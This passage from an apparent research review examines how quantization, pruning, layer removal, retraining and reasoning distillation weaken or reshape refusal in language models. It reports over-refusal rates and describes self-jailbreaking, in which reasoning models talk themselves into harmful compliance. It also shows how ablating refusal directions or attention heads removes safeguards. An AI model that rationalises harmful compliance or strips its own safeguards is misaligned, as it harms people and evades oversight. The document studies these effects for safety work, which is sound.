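The effect of these errors on refusal depends more on which layers they occur in than on what causes them. Zhang and colleagues added artificial noise to the activations of ten models and found that noise in the first four to seven layers caused nearly all the damage to refusal. In the first layer of Llama-2, the noise lowered the average cosine similarity between activations for different harmful requests from 0.52 to 0.40 and made them overlap more with activations for harmless requests. Llama-2's best refusal direction comes from layer 14, after these early layers. A compressed model could therefore keep a working refusal direction but fail to move harmful requests far enough along it, because its early layers no longer encode what those requests have in common.

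Rounding both weights and activations to 4 bits is harsher still. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) reports that standard methods lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on SafetyBench from 62.6 to 36.6. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test, so part of the drop may be a general loss of ability rather than a loss of refusal. Methods that reduced the rounding error recovered much of the lost score.

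### Circuit failures that accuracy does not reveal

Refusal rates and cosines don't show which components a compressed model uses. The best evidence on how circuits fail comes from Faumi and Sumanathilaka's October 2026 study of the 26-head circuit that GPT-2 uses to choose between two names. They made 12 pruned versions of the model by removing 30%, 50% or 70% of either the attention heads or the MLP units, chosen by magnitude or at random.

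Two of these versions each chose the right name 47.9% of the time, close to guessing, but for different reasons. Magnitude pruning of 70% of the heads deleted the ones that write the circuit's answer, so their contribution was exactly zero. Random removal of 70% of the MLP units left every head in place, but the heads no longer received enough information to favor either name. Faumi and Sumanathilaka distinguished the two cases by measuring how much each head added to the right name's score. Restoring heads might help the first model but not the second, which still has all of them.

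Accuracy can improve as a circuit gets worse. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of its MLP units, the model was right 17.7% of the time. Accuracy was 33.7% with 50% removed and 42.2% with 70% removed. In the intact model, the heads that copy names to the output raised the right name's score by 3.58 relative to the wrong one. After 30% pruning, they copied the wrong name and lowered the right name's relative score by 1.10. Heavier pruning weakened this effect until the model was close to guessing. Someone who saw only the accuracies might think the circuit had partly recovered.

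Which parts of a model matter also depends on the task. When GPT-2 completes a sentence with a later year than the one already mentioned, it relies mostly on MLPs. Removing 30% of the MLP units by magnitude cut accuracy on that task from 94.0% to 0.2%, while removing 30% of the attention heads left accuracy at 66.1%.

GPT-2 has no safety training, and this study deleted whole heads and units instead of single weights. Chhabra and Khalili's models also kept a direction that controlled refusal in the usual way, so there is no sign that their refusal mechanism had reversed. Refusal may be harder to delete cleanly than the choice between two names, because more components contribute to it. In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, disabling the 30 components that seemed most important for safety in a half-pruned model left a genuine refusal rate of 32.5%, compared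 with 32.6% after disabling random components.

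## Removing whole layers and retraining what is left

Layer removal, or depth pruning, is a form of structured pruning that deletes entire layers, whereas deleting or rounding individual weights leaves every layer in place. It poses a particular risk to refusal because it can delete one step of a mechanism and leave the others intact.

### How a model runs with layers missing

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the final vector is a sum. In a model with three layers,

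x₃ = x₀ + f₁(x₀) + f₂(x₁) + f₃(x₂)

Here fᵢ is what layer i adds, and xᵢ is the stream after that layer. Deleting the second layer gives

x₃′ = x₀ + f₁(x₀) + f₃(x₁)

Removing the second layer takes one term out of the sum, so the third layer receives x₁ instead of x₂. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* that this mismatch does little harm if x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal. Neighboring layers deep in a model usually do have similar outputs, except for the last layer. After a little retraining, Llama-2 models kept their accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, until about half their layers were removed. Mathematical reasoning got worse when any layers were removed.

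To choose layers, many researchers use the Block Influence score from Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*:

BI = 1 − average cosine similarity between the layer's input and output

Researchers run sample texts through the model, score each layer and delete the layers with the lowest scores. When Men and colleagues removed about 27% of Llama-2-7B this way, the model kept 86% of its average score on 13 benchmarks, but its score for writing summaries, which is included in that average, fell from 19.4 to 0.7.

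The formula can also give a low score to a layer that adds a refusal signal. Suppose an activation has a length of 100, and on harmful requests a layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 5, the same size as the projection gap in the earlier example. The cosine between input and output is 100/√(100² + 5²) = 0.9988, so the layer's BI is only 0.0012. If the layer adds nothing on other texts, its average score is even lower. The layer could therefore be among the first removed, even if it supplies the whole refusal signal.

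### How a cut can break the path to refusal

A refusal needs at least one layer that detects harm and another that turns that detection into words such as "I cannot". Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, measured these two steps in 18 pairs of base and chat models. For the second step, they converted the residual stream into token scores before and after each attention or MLP sublayer, and calculated how much the sublayer raised the scores of refusing tokens relative to complying ones. For example, if an MLP raises "Sorry" from 1 to 4 and leaves "Sure" at 3, it has added 3 points of evidence for refusing. They then subtracted the average evidence added on harmless requests from the average added on harmful ones.

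Attention in the early layers contributed most to separating harmful from harmless requests in both base and chat models. MLPs near the end added most of the evidence for refusing. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of the MLPs' positive contributions in base models and 64% in chat models. Converting intermediate activations into token scores tends to understate the role of early layers, but it does so in both kinds of model, so it doesn't explain why the share is higher in chat models.

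If the early layers are removed, the late MLPs receive no signal. If the late MLPs are removed, the model may still detect the harm but not refuse. Removing layers in between could change the signal so that the late MLPs respond to it less.

Other studies disagree about where the vulnerable layers are. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) deleted runs of consecutive layers from four models until the models answered harmful requests. The layers whose removal caused this were mostly early ones, and deleting later layers had little effect. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes copying weights from safety-trained models into counterparts without safety training. Refusal transferred mainly through the MLPs, especially those in the middle of the network, and copying additional MLPs sometimes reduced it.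 According to *Refusal is redundantly distributed not localized*, no single layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is necessary for refusal.

These results may be compatible. Several late layers could add the same evidence, so the model can do without any one of them, while nothing can replace the early detection of harm. The effect of a cut would then depend on which layers are removed together.

A related kind of shortening provides causal evidence that a model can detect harm but fail to refuse. Recurrent-depth models apply one block of layers several times, and running fewer loops reduces computation without changing any weights. In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) ran Ouro-1.4B-Thinking with one loop instead of four. Among coherent answers to harmful requests, refusals fell from 87% to 31%. A simple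 classifier could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests using the model's activations, with an AUC of 0.967 compared with 0.986 at full depth (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

When Azizi and colleagues added the full-depth refusal direction back at one loop, refusal of harmful requests rose from 32% to 91%, and refusal of harmless ones rose from 49% to 69%. In two other Ouro models, the same edit raised the two rates by similar amounts, so those models refused more often but no more selectively.

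### Refusal in four shortened models

Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, tracked refusal through layer removal and retraining in four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. They removed between an eighth and a quarter of each model's layers, choosing those with the lowest Block Influence but always keeping the first layer.

The refusal test used 100 unsafe and 100 benign prompts from XSTest, a collection whose benign prompts often sound dangerous. An answer counted as a refusal if its first 300 characters contained one of 27 phrases. One researcher labeled 240 answers by hand, without seeing which model wrote them, and agreed with the phrase matching on 92% of them.

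The models refused 66% to 97% of the unsafe prompts before pruning and 29% to 51% afterwards. Other abilities declined more. No model kept more than 7% of its score on school mathematics or more than 5% on function calling (writing correct commands for other software).

The overall safety score looks much better than those refusal rates suggest. It averages the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of benign prompts not refused:

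score = (U + 1 − B) / 2

U is the refusal rate on unsafe prompts and B the rate on benign ones. Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.83 before pruning and kept 75% of that, or about 0.62. But a model that refuses everything scores 0.5, as does one that refuses nothing or refuses at random. To correct for this, Dhoka and colleagues subtract 0.5 from both scores before dividing:

(0.62 − 0.5) / (0.83 − 0.5) = 0.12 / 0.33 = 0.36

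The result with unrounded scores is 0.39, so Llama had lost more than 60% of its ability to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

| Model | Layers | Layers removed, counting from 0 | Score kept | Kept after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 12, 13 | 75% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 13–16, 24–26 | 80% | 37% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 24 | 6, 20–22 | 77% | 29% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 16 | 8, 13 | 85% | 64% |

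Pruning removed one of the four layers in OLMo's last quarter and about half of the layers in the last quarter of the other models. This fits Weng's finding that late layers contribute most to refusals. However, OLMo also kept more of its ability to follow instructions and produce structured output than the other models, so it may have been less damaged overall.

Some of the lost refusals may be gibberish and not harmful answers, because Dhoka and colleagues relied on phrase-matching and didn't judge whether the answers to unsafe prompts would help anyone. Azizi and colleagues did filter out broken text when they removed layers from two ordinary models without retraining, and they found a different pattern:

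| Model | Layers removed | Coherent answers to harmful requests | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 of 28 | 99.6% | 80% | 5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1 | 98% | 78% | 5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2 | 35% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 of 28 | 100% | 98.5% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 72% | 98% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 23% | 100% | 88.5% |

Both studies removed layers from Qwen2.5-1.5B. With seven layers removed, it refused at most 51% of Dhoka's unsafe prompts. With six removed, every coherent answer to Azizi's harmful requests was a refusal, and so were most answers to harmless ones. The difference could come from the choice of layers or from the coherence filter, which left only 60 of 260 answers in the six-layer case. Pruning can evidently make the same model seem too compliant or too cautious.

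### What the healing data brings back

After removing layers, Gromov and colleagues briefly retrained the models on ordinary web text, a step they call healing. This restored most of the models' ability to predict the next token. Other researchers have the original model write the training answers, which makes healing a form of distillation. In *Self-Data Distillation for Recovering Quality in Pruned Large Language Models*, Thangarasa, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) removed six of 32 layers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model recovered to 91.2% of its original accuracy when they trained it on answers that the unpruned model had rewritten, and to 81.7% when they trained it on the standard answers, but they didn't measure safety.

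Dhoka and colleagues also used the unpruned model's answers. They prepared six sets of about 1,300 prompts, covering structured output, function calling, instructions, mathematics, safety and general questions. The safety set mixed harmful requests with ordinary instructions. Where they could check answers automatically, as in mathematics, they kept only the successful ones. The main runs used one million tokens.

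They compared several ways of dividing those tokens. The simplest gave each set an equal share. Another gave more to the abilities that pruning had damaged most. A third used 21 short trial runs to plan the mixture, and for Qwen it assigned nothing to the safety set. All the Qwen runs below used the same training method, so only the mixture and the number of tokens differ:

| Version of Qwen2.5-1.5B | Unsafe refused | Benign refused | Safety score |
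| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 97% | 51% | 0.73 |
| Equal shares, 1 million tokens | about 99% | 59% | 0.70 |
| Equal shares, 4.48 million tokens | about 98% | 52% | 0.73 |
| Shares by damage, 1 million tokens | about 68% | 9% | 0.80 |
| Planned mixture without safety examples, 1 million tokens | 50% | 6% | 0.72 |

The approximate rates follow from the published scores and benign refusal rates.

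Healing on equal shares of safety and other data restored both the original model's refusals and its over-refusal. The training answers came from a model that refused half of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, and the ordinary instructions in the safety set probably included too few such prompts to teach the difference. Without safety examples, the healed model answered nearly all the harmless prompts but also half of the unsafe ones.

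Dividing the retraining according to damage gave safety a small share, probably around 5%, because the uncorrected score made safety look fairly intact. The resulting model scored better than the original but still answered about a third of the unsafe prompts.

These results show why researchers should report refusal rates for unsafe and benign prompts separately. Between the original Qwen and the version healed without safety examples, U fell by 47 points and B by 45. The formula subtracts B from U, so the score fell by only one point and the model seemed to have kept 99% of its safety. Someone who saw only one of the rates would conclude either that healing had failed, from the unsafe prompts, or that it had greatly improved the model, from the benign ones. SmolLM2's two rates also moved together. It refused 75% of unsafe and 21% of benign prompts after healing with equal shares, but 43%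 and 8% after healing with one of the planned mixtures.

### Restored mechanism or new one?

Dhoka and colleagues measured only behavior, so their results don't show how the healed models refuse. Training may have reconnected the old mechanism across the removed layers, the model may have learned a new one from the safety examples, or other components may have taken over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a way to find attention heads in GPT-2 that matter only when the usual ones are disabled, and a shortened model might rely on similar backups for refusal.

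The pruned Qwen model refused between 29% and 51% of unsafe prompts. Retraining without safety examples left it at 50%, a gain of at most about 20 points and far less than training with safety examples produced. This could mean that the model had to learn to refuse again, but the evidence is weak. Ordinary fine-tuning can itself reduce refusal, as Wei and colleagues found with 100 harmless examples, so the retraining might have reconnected the refusal mechanism and suppressed it at the same time.

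Healing can also compensate for the loss of very different sets of layers. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), models that had lost a random quarter of their layers performed nearly as well after healing as models from which the researchers had carefully chosen the layers to remove. That result concerns ordinary benchmarks, but it shows that good performance after healing is weak evidence of which parts of the original model survived.

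Researchers could separate the explanations by locating the refusal direction in the original model, then comparing the pruned model before healing, after healing with safety examples, and after healing without them. A layer-pruned model still shares the original's coordinates, so they could remove the original's direction from each version and see whether refusals stop. They could also add it to the unhealed model. If that brought back refusals of harmful requests but not of harmless ones, the later layers could still use the signal.

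A control is essential because new training might reuse the old direction. Researchers could start with the base version of the same model, which has had no safety training. They would remove the same layers and retrain it on the same examples. Any refusals it learned would have to come from those examples or from pretraining.

| Explanation | What the experiment would find |
| --- | --- |
| Old mechanism reconnected | Removing the original's direction stops the healed model's refusals; the base model needs many more examples to reach the same refusal rate |
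| Backup components took over | The components that now produce refusals could already do so in the original when researchers disabled its main ones |
| New mechanism learned | Removing the original's direction has little effect, but removing a newly extracted one stops refusals; the base model learns to refuse about as quickly |

No study described here has run this experiment on a layer-pruned or width-pruned chat model. Azizi and colleagues came closest, with a version of Qwen3-1.7B shortened from 28 to 21 layers. A classifier could still separate harmful from harmless requests using the shortened model's activations, with an AUC of 0.978, and the original model's refusal direction alone separated them almost as well, at 0.968. The cosine similarity between the two models' refusal directions was only 0.53, though part of that difference may come from comparing different depths. The shortened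 model also solved less than 1% of the mathematics problems. Azizi and colleagues didn't retrain it after removing the layers, and they tested removing and adding the refusal direction only on the looped models.

Chhabra and Khalili ran such causal tests on pruned chat models, but none of those models had lost whole layers. Haskins and Adams, and separately Faumi and Sumanathilaka, compared circuits in models with missing layers, heads or MLP units, but neither pair studied refusal.

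## Distilling ordinary skills into a student that already refuses

Retraining can also damage refusal in a model that still has all its layers. Developers often take a small, safety-trained chat model and distill ordinary skills into it, such as following instructions or solving mathematics problems. The data are harmless, so the student never sees the teacher refuse. The risk is that this training damages the student's existing refusal mechanism.

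This case is fairly easy to study. The student shares coordinates with its earlier version, so researchers can use cosine similarity to compare the refusal directions before and after distillation.

### The same data in two formats

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, tested whether the format of the training text matters. They distilled Llama-3.1-8B into Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-9B into Gemma-2-2B, and Qwen2.5-7B into Qwen2.5-3B, using the safety-trained chat version of every model. They trained on 11,435 examples from Dolly, a collection of everyday instructions and answers. The loss gave equal weight to the correct answers and the teacher's probabilities.

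They trained the students with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + B · A

Here B had eight columns and A had eight rows, so for a 3,072-by-3,072 matrix, training adjusts about 49,000 numbers instead of 9.4 million. Budathoki and colleagues expect full training to have similar effects but didn't test it.

They trained two versions of each student. For one, they put every instruction in the student's usual chat template, which marks the speaker and the end of each turn. For the other, they wrote the same instructions as plain text under a heading. They then tested both versions on harmful requests in the chat template, as in normal use. The requests included 440 from SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 kinds of unsafe request, and 1,600 based on HarmBench.

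| Student | Benchmark | Attack success before distillation | After, without chat template | After, with chat template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Llama | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Llama | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Qwen | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

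The chat template made every student less safe than the plain format did. The rises of four or five points for Llama and Qwen on SORRY-Bench could be chance, given only 440 prompts, but the largest rises are far beyond chance. The automated judges that scored the responses differ between benchmarks, so comparing students within a row is more reliable than comparing rows.

Distillation itself may not be the main cause. Budathoki and colleagues also fine-tuned the students on Dolly's answers without a teacher. With the chat template, Gemma's attack success rate on SORRY-Bench rose to 53.2%, slightly higher than after distillation, and Qwen's results were about the same with either method. Only Llama on HarmBench had a much higher attack success rate with a teacher (39.8%) than without one (22.5%).

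Some of the fine-tuning figures may be unreliable. On two other benchmarks, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, several appear to be fractions in a table of percentages. For example, Llama's 0.04 on AdvBench probably means 4%, which would be a rise of about one point from 2.98%, but the table lists a fall of 2.94 points. Gemma's SORRY-Bench result after fine-tuning without the chat template is 28.71% in one table and 17.80% in another.

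### Why the template might matter

Budathoki and colleagues suggest that a chat model's refusals depend on the chat template's markers, especially those where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Training on thousands of compliant answers at that point could weaken this dependence. This is a hypothesis, but it fits earlier evidence that deleting the template tokens after an instruction greatly reduces refusals.

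Another possibility is that students trained without the template learned less that carried over to chat. On ordinary instructions, Gemma's score for overlap with reference answers rose from 22.4 to 30.2 with the chat template but only to 23.6 without it. Budathoki and colleagues reject this explanation because Llama distilled without the template learned less than Llama fine-tuned with it but did worse on HarmBench. That comparison relies on the 29.8% in the table, which is an unusual result.

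Mixing the formats provides a better argument. When half of Gemma's examples used the chat template, its ordinary score reached 29.6, nearly the maximum, and attack success on SORRY-Bench was 38.9%. Using the template for all the examples raised attack success by another 12 points but the ordinary score by only 0.6. Safety therefore kept falling after the student had learned most of what it could from Dolly.

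To find out whether the student's template or the teacher's was responsible, Budathoki and colleagues let the two models read the same instruction in different formats:

| Student's format | Teacher's format | Gemma, SORRY-Bench | Llama, HarmBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | Plain | 19.2% | 29.8% |
| Plain | Chat | 16.9% | 11.4% |
| Chat | Plain | 18.3% | 13.4% |
| Chat | Chat | 51.4% | 39.8% |

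They conclude that the student's template is the main cause. The evidence for this is weak, because changing the student's template alone raised attack success by only one or two points. Most of the damage appeared only when both models used the chat template, and Llama also did badly when both used plain text.

The result for a chat-format student with a plain-format teacher is hard to explain. Half of that student's loss still came from Dolly's answers in the chat template, and training on those answers alone had raised Gemma's attack success to 53.2%. Perhaps the mismatched teacher kept the student close to its earlier behavior, or perhaps the student learned little. Scores on ordinary tasks would help distinguish these explanations, but Budathoki and colleagues give only safety scores for the mismatched pairs.

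They suggest training students without the chat template and deploying them with it. Training without the template did most of its damage on requests that also lacked it, while training with the template did damage in both formats. The suggestion offers less protection when users can choose the format, as anyone running an open model can. On SORRY-Bench requests sent without the template, distillation without it raised attack success from 19.9% to 41.0% in Gemma, from 35.2% to 50.6% in Llama and from 44.9% to 57.7% in Qwen.

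### What happened to the refusal direction

Budathoki and colleagues extracted a refusal direction from each student before and after distillation, using SORRY-Bench for the harmful requests and Dolly for the harmless ones. They measured the projection gap along each student's current direction, but the gap along the old direction better shows whether the old mechanism survives. Since the measured gap equals the length of the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, multiplying it by the cosine between the old and current directions gives the gap along the old one. For Gemma with the chat template, this is 176 × 0.53 = 93, or 25% of the original 369. The last column lists the result for every student, assuming that the cosine and the gap describe the same layer.

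| Student | Training format | Cosine with old direction | Projection gap | Gap kept along old direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma | Plain | 0.99 | 369 → 356 | 96% |
| Gemma | Chat | 0.53 | 369 → 176 | 25% |
| Llama | Plain | 0.97 | 20.4 → 20.9 | 99% |
| Llama | Chat | 0.75 | 20.4 → 18.5 | 68% |
| Qwen | Plain | 0.99 | 118 → 111 | 93% |
| Qwen | Chat | 0.54 | 118 → 83 | 38% |

Within each family, the student whose direction changed more also became less safe. Across families, however, the size of the change poorly predicts how much safety a student lost. Among the chat-format students, Llama kept the most of its old gap but had the largest rise on HarmBench (28 points), while Gemma kept the least and had the smallest rise (8 points).

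Part of the change might be unrelated to refusal. The training data and the harmless instructions in the comparison both came from Dolly. Training on Dolly in the chat template could shift the activations for those instructions and so move the direction, even if the activations for harmful requests did not change. Using a different set of harmless instructions would have avoided this.

In the Llama student trained on plain text, the direction hardly moved and the gap grew slightly, yet attack success on HarmBench rose by 18 points. With 1,600 prompts, sampling variation can't explain a rise that large. A student can therefore keep this geometry and still become less likely to refuse.

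However, the rise seems specific to one combination of teacher format, loss and test format. It disappeared when the teacher used the chat template, and when Budathoki and colleagues swapped the student and teacher in the KL term (12.6%, against 12.2% before distillation). It nearly disappeared when they tested without the markers for the start of the text and the end of a turn (17.5%, against 16.4% before distillation).

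The geometry may also not reflect the damage because it was measured on different requests. Budathoki and colleagues measured the direction on SORRY-Bench, where this student's attack success rose by less than one point. HarmBench requests might lie closer to harmless ones along this direction, or later layers might respond to them differently.

An appendix describes small causal tests on 40 SORRY-Bench requests. Removing the current refusal direction from the chat-format students raised attack success from 25% to 62.5% in Gemma and from 20% to 55% in Qwen, so these students still depended on a refusal direction, though it differed slightly from the old one. In Llama the rate fell from 35% to 20%, but nine of the 40 answers were repetitive or off topic, compared with one before the removal, and the judge counted those as safe.

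Adding the original direction to the plain-format students lowered attack success in all three families, to 5% in Llama and 0% in the other two. Adding it to the chat-format students, which had lost more, would have been a more informative test.

### Students that learn to reason

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Developers often produce small ones by training a student on a large model's written reasoning, a form of off-policy distillation. The best-known examples were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model.

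*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) gives reasons to doubt the common view among researchers that DeepSeek's students are chat models that lost their safety. The 8B student started as Llama-3.1-8B and the 7B student as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model. DeepSeek trained both on about 800,000 samples from R1 and documents no safety training for either. It did train R1 with a safety reward, so the students may have learned some of their refusals from R1's answers.

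Studies of these students' behavior disagree widely:

- *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared six of them with their undistilled base models. Two measures of refusal fell by 1.3 and 4.9 points, but the rate of harmful answers fell too, by 2.5 points.
- Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested these and other reasoning models on 313 harmful requests. Attack success was between 60% and 95%, compared with under 5% for the models they started from.
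- Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, measured about 32% for DeepSeek's 7B and 8B students on plain harmful requests.
- *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found severe over-refusal. Distilled models refused 32% of harmless moral questions, while ordinary chat models refused 0.5%.

Differences in scoring explain some of this. Yong and Bach's judge rated harm from 1 to 5, and they counted any answer rated 2 or higher as a success, while Yin and colleagues used a yes-or-no classifier. The studies also use different comparison models. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a survey of 32 open models, concludes that distillation may systematically degrade safety, but released models differ in many ways besides distillation.

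*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) reports that off-policy distillation without later on-policy training cut a robustness score from 56.9 to 2.6. The score comes from language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a subtly reworded sentence, and does not measure refusal.

Cleaner evidence comes from students that start as safety-trained chat models. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the chat versions of Qwen2.5 on 10,000 examples of distilled reasoning about mathematics, code and general problems. On 300 harmful requests, the share of harmful answers rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7B model. Scores on hard science and mathematics questions changed little.

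The effect isn't universal. Zhu and colleagues looked for models that lost safety while keeping their reasoning ability. The 14B Qwen, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 3 3B didn't fit this pattern. Ministral became much worse at reasoning but didn't give more harmful answers.

Reasoning itself seems to contribute. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight models on mathematics problems and found that harmful answers became more common in most of them. Fine-tuning on reasoning raised the rate of harmful answers by 5.3 points, but the rate stayed almost unchanged when they fine-tuned the models only to copy parts of the same problem texts.

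The style of the reasoning mattered more than its length. Yan and colleagues had another model rewrite long solutions to include shortcuts, such as looking for easy confirmation of a first guess. In the four non-modular models, training on these solutions raised harmful answers by an average of 12.9 points, while training on versions with such shortcuts removed lowered them by 2.9 points. A teacher's reasoning habits could therefore affect a student's safety even if every training problem is about arithmetic.

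### Recognizing harm but answering anyway

Several of these studies also looked inside the models, and they agree on one point. The students can usually still recognize a harmful request.

Zhu and colleagues trained two linear classifiers, or probes, on activations at each layer. One predicted whether a request was harmful, and the other whether the model would refuse it. After distillation, the harmfulness probe still reached an accuracy of 0.98 in both models, but the refusal probe did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the student still encodes whether a request is harmful but no longer encodes the decision to refuse.

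The second result has another possible explanation. A chat model has to choose between refusing and answering as it begins its reply, but a reasoning model can choose later, in its chain of thought. A probe that reads activations before the reasoning starts could fail because the model hasn't chosen yet.

Harmful answers can increase without a consistent shift along the safety direction. Zhu and colleagues computed a direction that separates refusals from compliant answers and measured how far fine-tuning had shifted activations along it. In the 7B model, activations in all the layers they selected moved away from refusal, by an average of 7.1. In the 3B model, the shifts varied in sign across layers and averaged almost zero, though its harmful answers had also doubled.

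Yong and Bach asked the reasoning models whether each request was safe. The models labeled 95% to 99% of the harmful requests unsafe but complied with most of them. The models' chains of thought often contained an excuse, such as that the user might be a security professional or writing a story. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. It appeared in 20% to 60% of the successful attacks, so many of those attacks succeeded for some other reason.

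They studied the effect of these excuses in s1.1-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B's chat model fine-tuned on 1,000 reasoning examples. They extracted one direction for compliance and another for perceived harm from the original chat model. Fine-tuning had moved harmful requests toward compliance, mainly in later layers, before the model wrote a word.

Across 102 examples, a self-jailbreaking sentence, in which the model gave an excuse for answering, raised the compliance score by a further 3.1 and lowered perceived harm by 2.9. When Yong and Bach made the model rewrite the sentence without an excuse, compliance changed by −0.2 and perceived harm by 0.1. Adding the perceived-harm direction after an excuse brought back refusals. The original model's directions still worked in the fine-tuned model, which suggests that much of the original refusal mechanism had survived and that the training had made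 answering more likely.

Yin and colleagues trained a probe on DeepSeek's students to estimate the chance of refusal from the activations at each token of the chain of thought. On harmful requests, the estimate rose during the reasoning and leveled off near the values of safer models. It then fell sharply at the last few tokens, the fixed text that closes the reasoning and opens the answer. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff.

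Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small set of attention heads, mostly in deeper layers, that lower the refusal estimate. Disabling about 3% of the model's heads reduced attack success to below 10%. This is good causal evidence that the students could refuse more often than they did. They caution that disabling heads may also harm other abilities.

Before the cliff, the probe may be measuring harmful subject matter instead of an intention to refuse, because its refusal examples came from harmful requests and its other examples from ordinary conversations. If so, the high estimates during the reasoning show only that the model detected the harm, which the other studies also found.

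Yan and colleagues found something similar in Qwen3-4B, which was distilled from larger Qwen3 models. Harmful and harmless requests stayed well separated in its activations whether or not it reasoned first. The signals for refusing and complying were also separate when it answered immediately, but they overlapped during the chain of thought. It gave harmful answers to 22.9% of harmful requests with reasoning on and 15.4% with reasoning off. The gap was larger in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, at 23.1% with reasoning on and 7.6% with it off. That model went through full post-training instead of distillation, so reasoning before answering can weaken refusal in models that weren't distilled.

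### When the first sentence decides

Yamaguchi and colleagues investigated where in the chain of thought the decision is made. For nearly 2,000 harmful and borderline prompts, they had each of four models write five chains of thought, then five answers from each chain. If the prompt alone decided the outcome, all 25 answers would agree. In all four models, answers to many prompts instead agreed within a chain but differed between chains, as expected if the chain decided the outcome.

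On prompts where the chain of thought clearly mattered, the first sentence of the chain often determined whether DeepSeek's 8B student complied. One prompt asked for help with identity theft. The model's average compliance score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.00 when it began by remarking that someone was asking how to do this, and 0.98 when it began by trying to figure out how someone might do it.

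The same openings had nearly the same effect in DeepSeek's 7B student, with scores of 0.13 and 1.00. The two students started from different models but shared a teacher, so both may have learned the link between opening and outcome from R1's writing. If so, part of their refusal mechanism didn't come from the starting models. But an opening that takes on the user's task might push any model toward answering, and Yamaguchi and colleagues didn't try the openings on R1 or on a model without R1's training.

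GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained explicitly to reason about safety rules, reached its decision more gradually. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distilled students may copy the form of deliberation without its full function. This is a guess, because the two models also differ in size and safety training.

Removing a refusal direction raised compliance with harmful requests in all four models, but less reliably than in chat models. It also usually lowered scores on ordinary reasoning tasks by 5% to 30%. Because the weaker effect also appeared in GPT-OSS-20B, it probably has more to do with reasoning than with distillation. A comparison between a distilled reasoning model and the chat model it came from could miss much of what now controls refusal if it tests only at the end of the prompt.

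### Shortening the reasoning

Long chains of thought are expensive, so developers also train models to reason more briefly. This leaves the model the same size but changes a process that now affects its refusals. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, tested several such methods on 400 harmful requests from HarmBench. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Method | Safe responses | Average tokens |
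| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68.8% | 682 |
| L1, exact length | 58.8% | 553 |
| L1, maximum length | 58.0% | 505 |
| Instruction to be concise | 63.0% | 880 |
| TokenSkip | 65.3% | 500 |
| Preference training | 65.0% | 648 |

L1 did the most damage. It uses reinforcement learning to control the length of the reasoning, although Zeng and colleagues label it distillation. TokenSkip removes less important tokens from the chain of reasoning, and the preference training rewarded answers that were both shorter and better. With 400 prompts, the losses of about four points from these two methods could be due to chance.

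Zeng and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call conjecture. Training for brevity may overwrite weights that support refusal, or a long chain of thought may give the model time to detect harm and revise its response.

Their own figures are evidence against the second explanation. TokenSkip shortened responses as much as L1 did but reduced safety far less, and telling the model to be concise made its responses to these requests longer but still lowered the share that were safe. In a newer DeepSeek distillation based on Qwen3-8B, preference training cut the average response from 1,378 tokens to 376 and raised the safe share from 71.5% to 82.2%. Yin and colleagues likewise found that cutting the reasoning short made DeepSeek's students refuse more often.

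Overwritten weights fit the L1 result better, but Zeng and colleagues didn't examine any model's activations or weights. The instruction to be concise changes no weights, so its loss of almost six points, if real, needs a different explanation.

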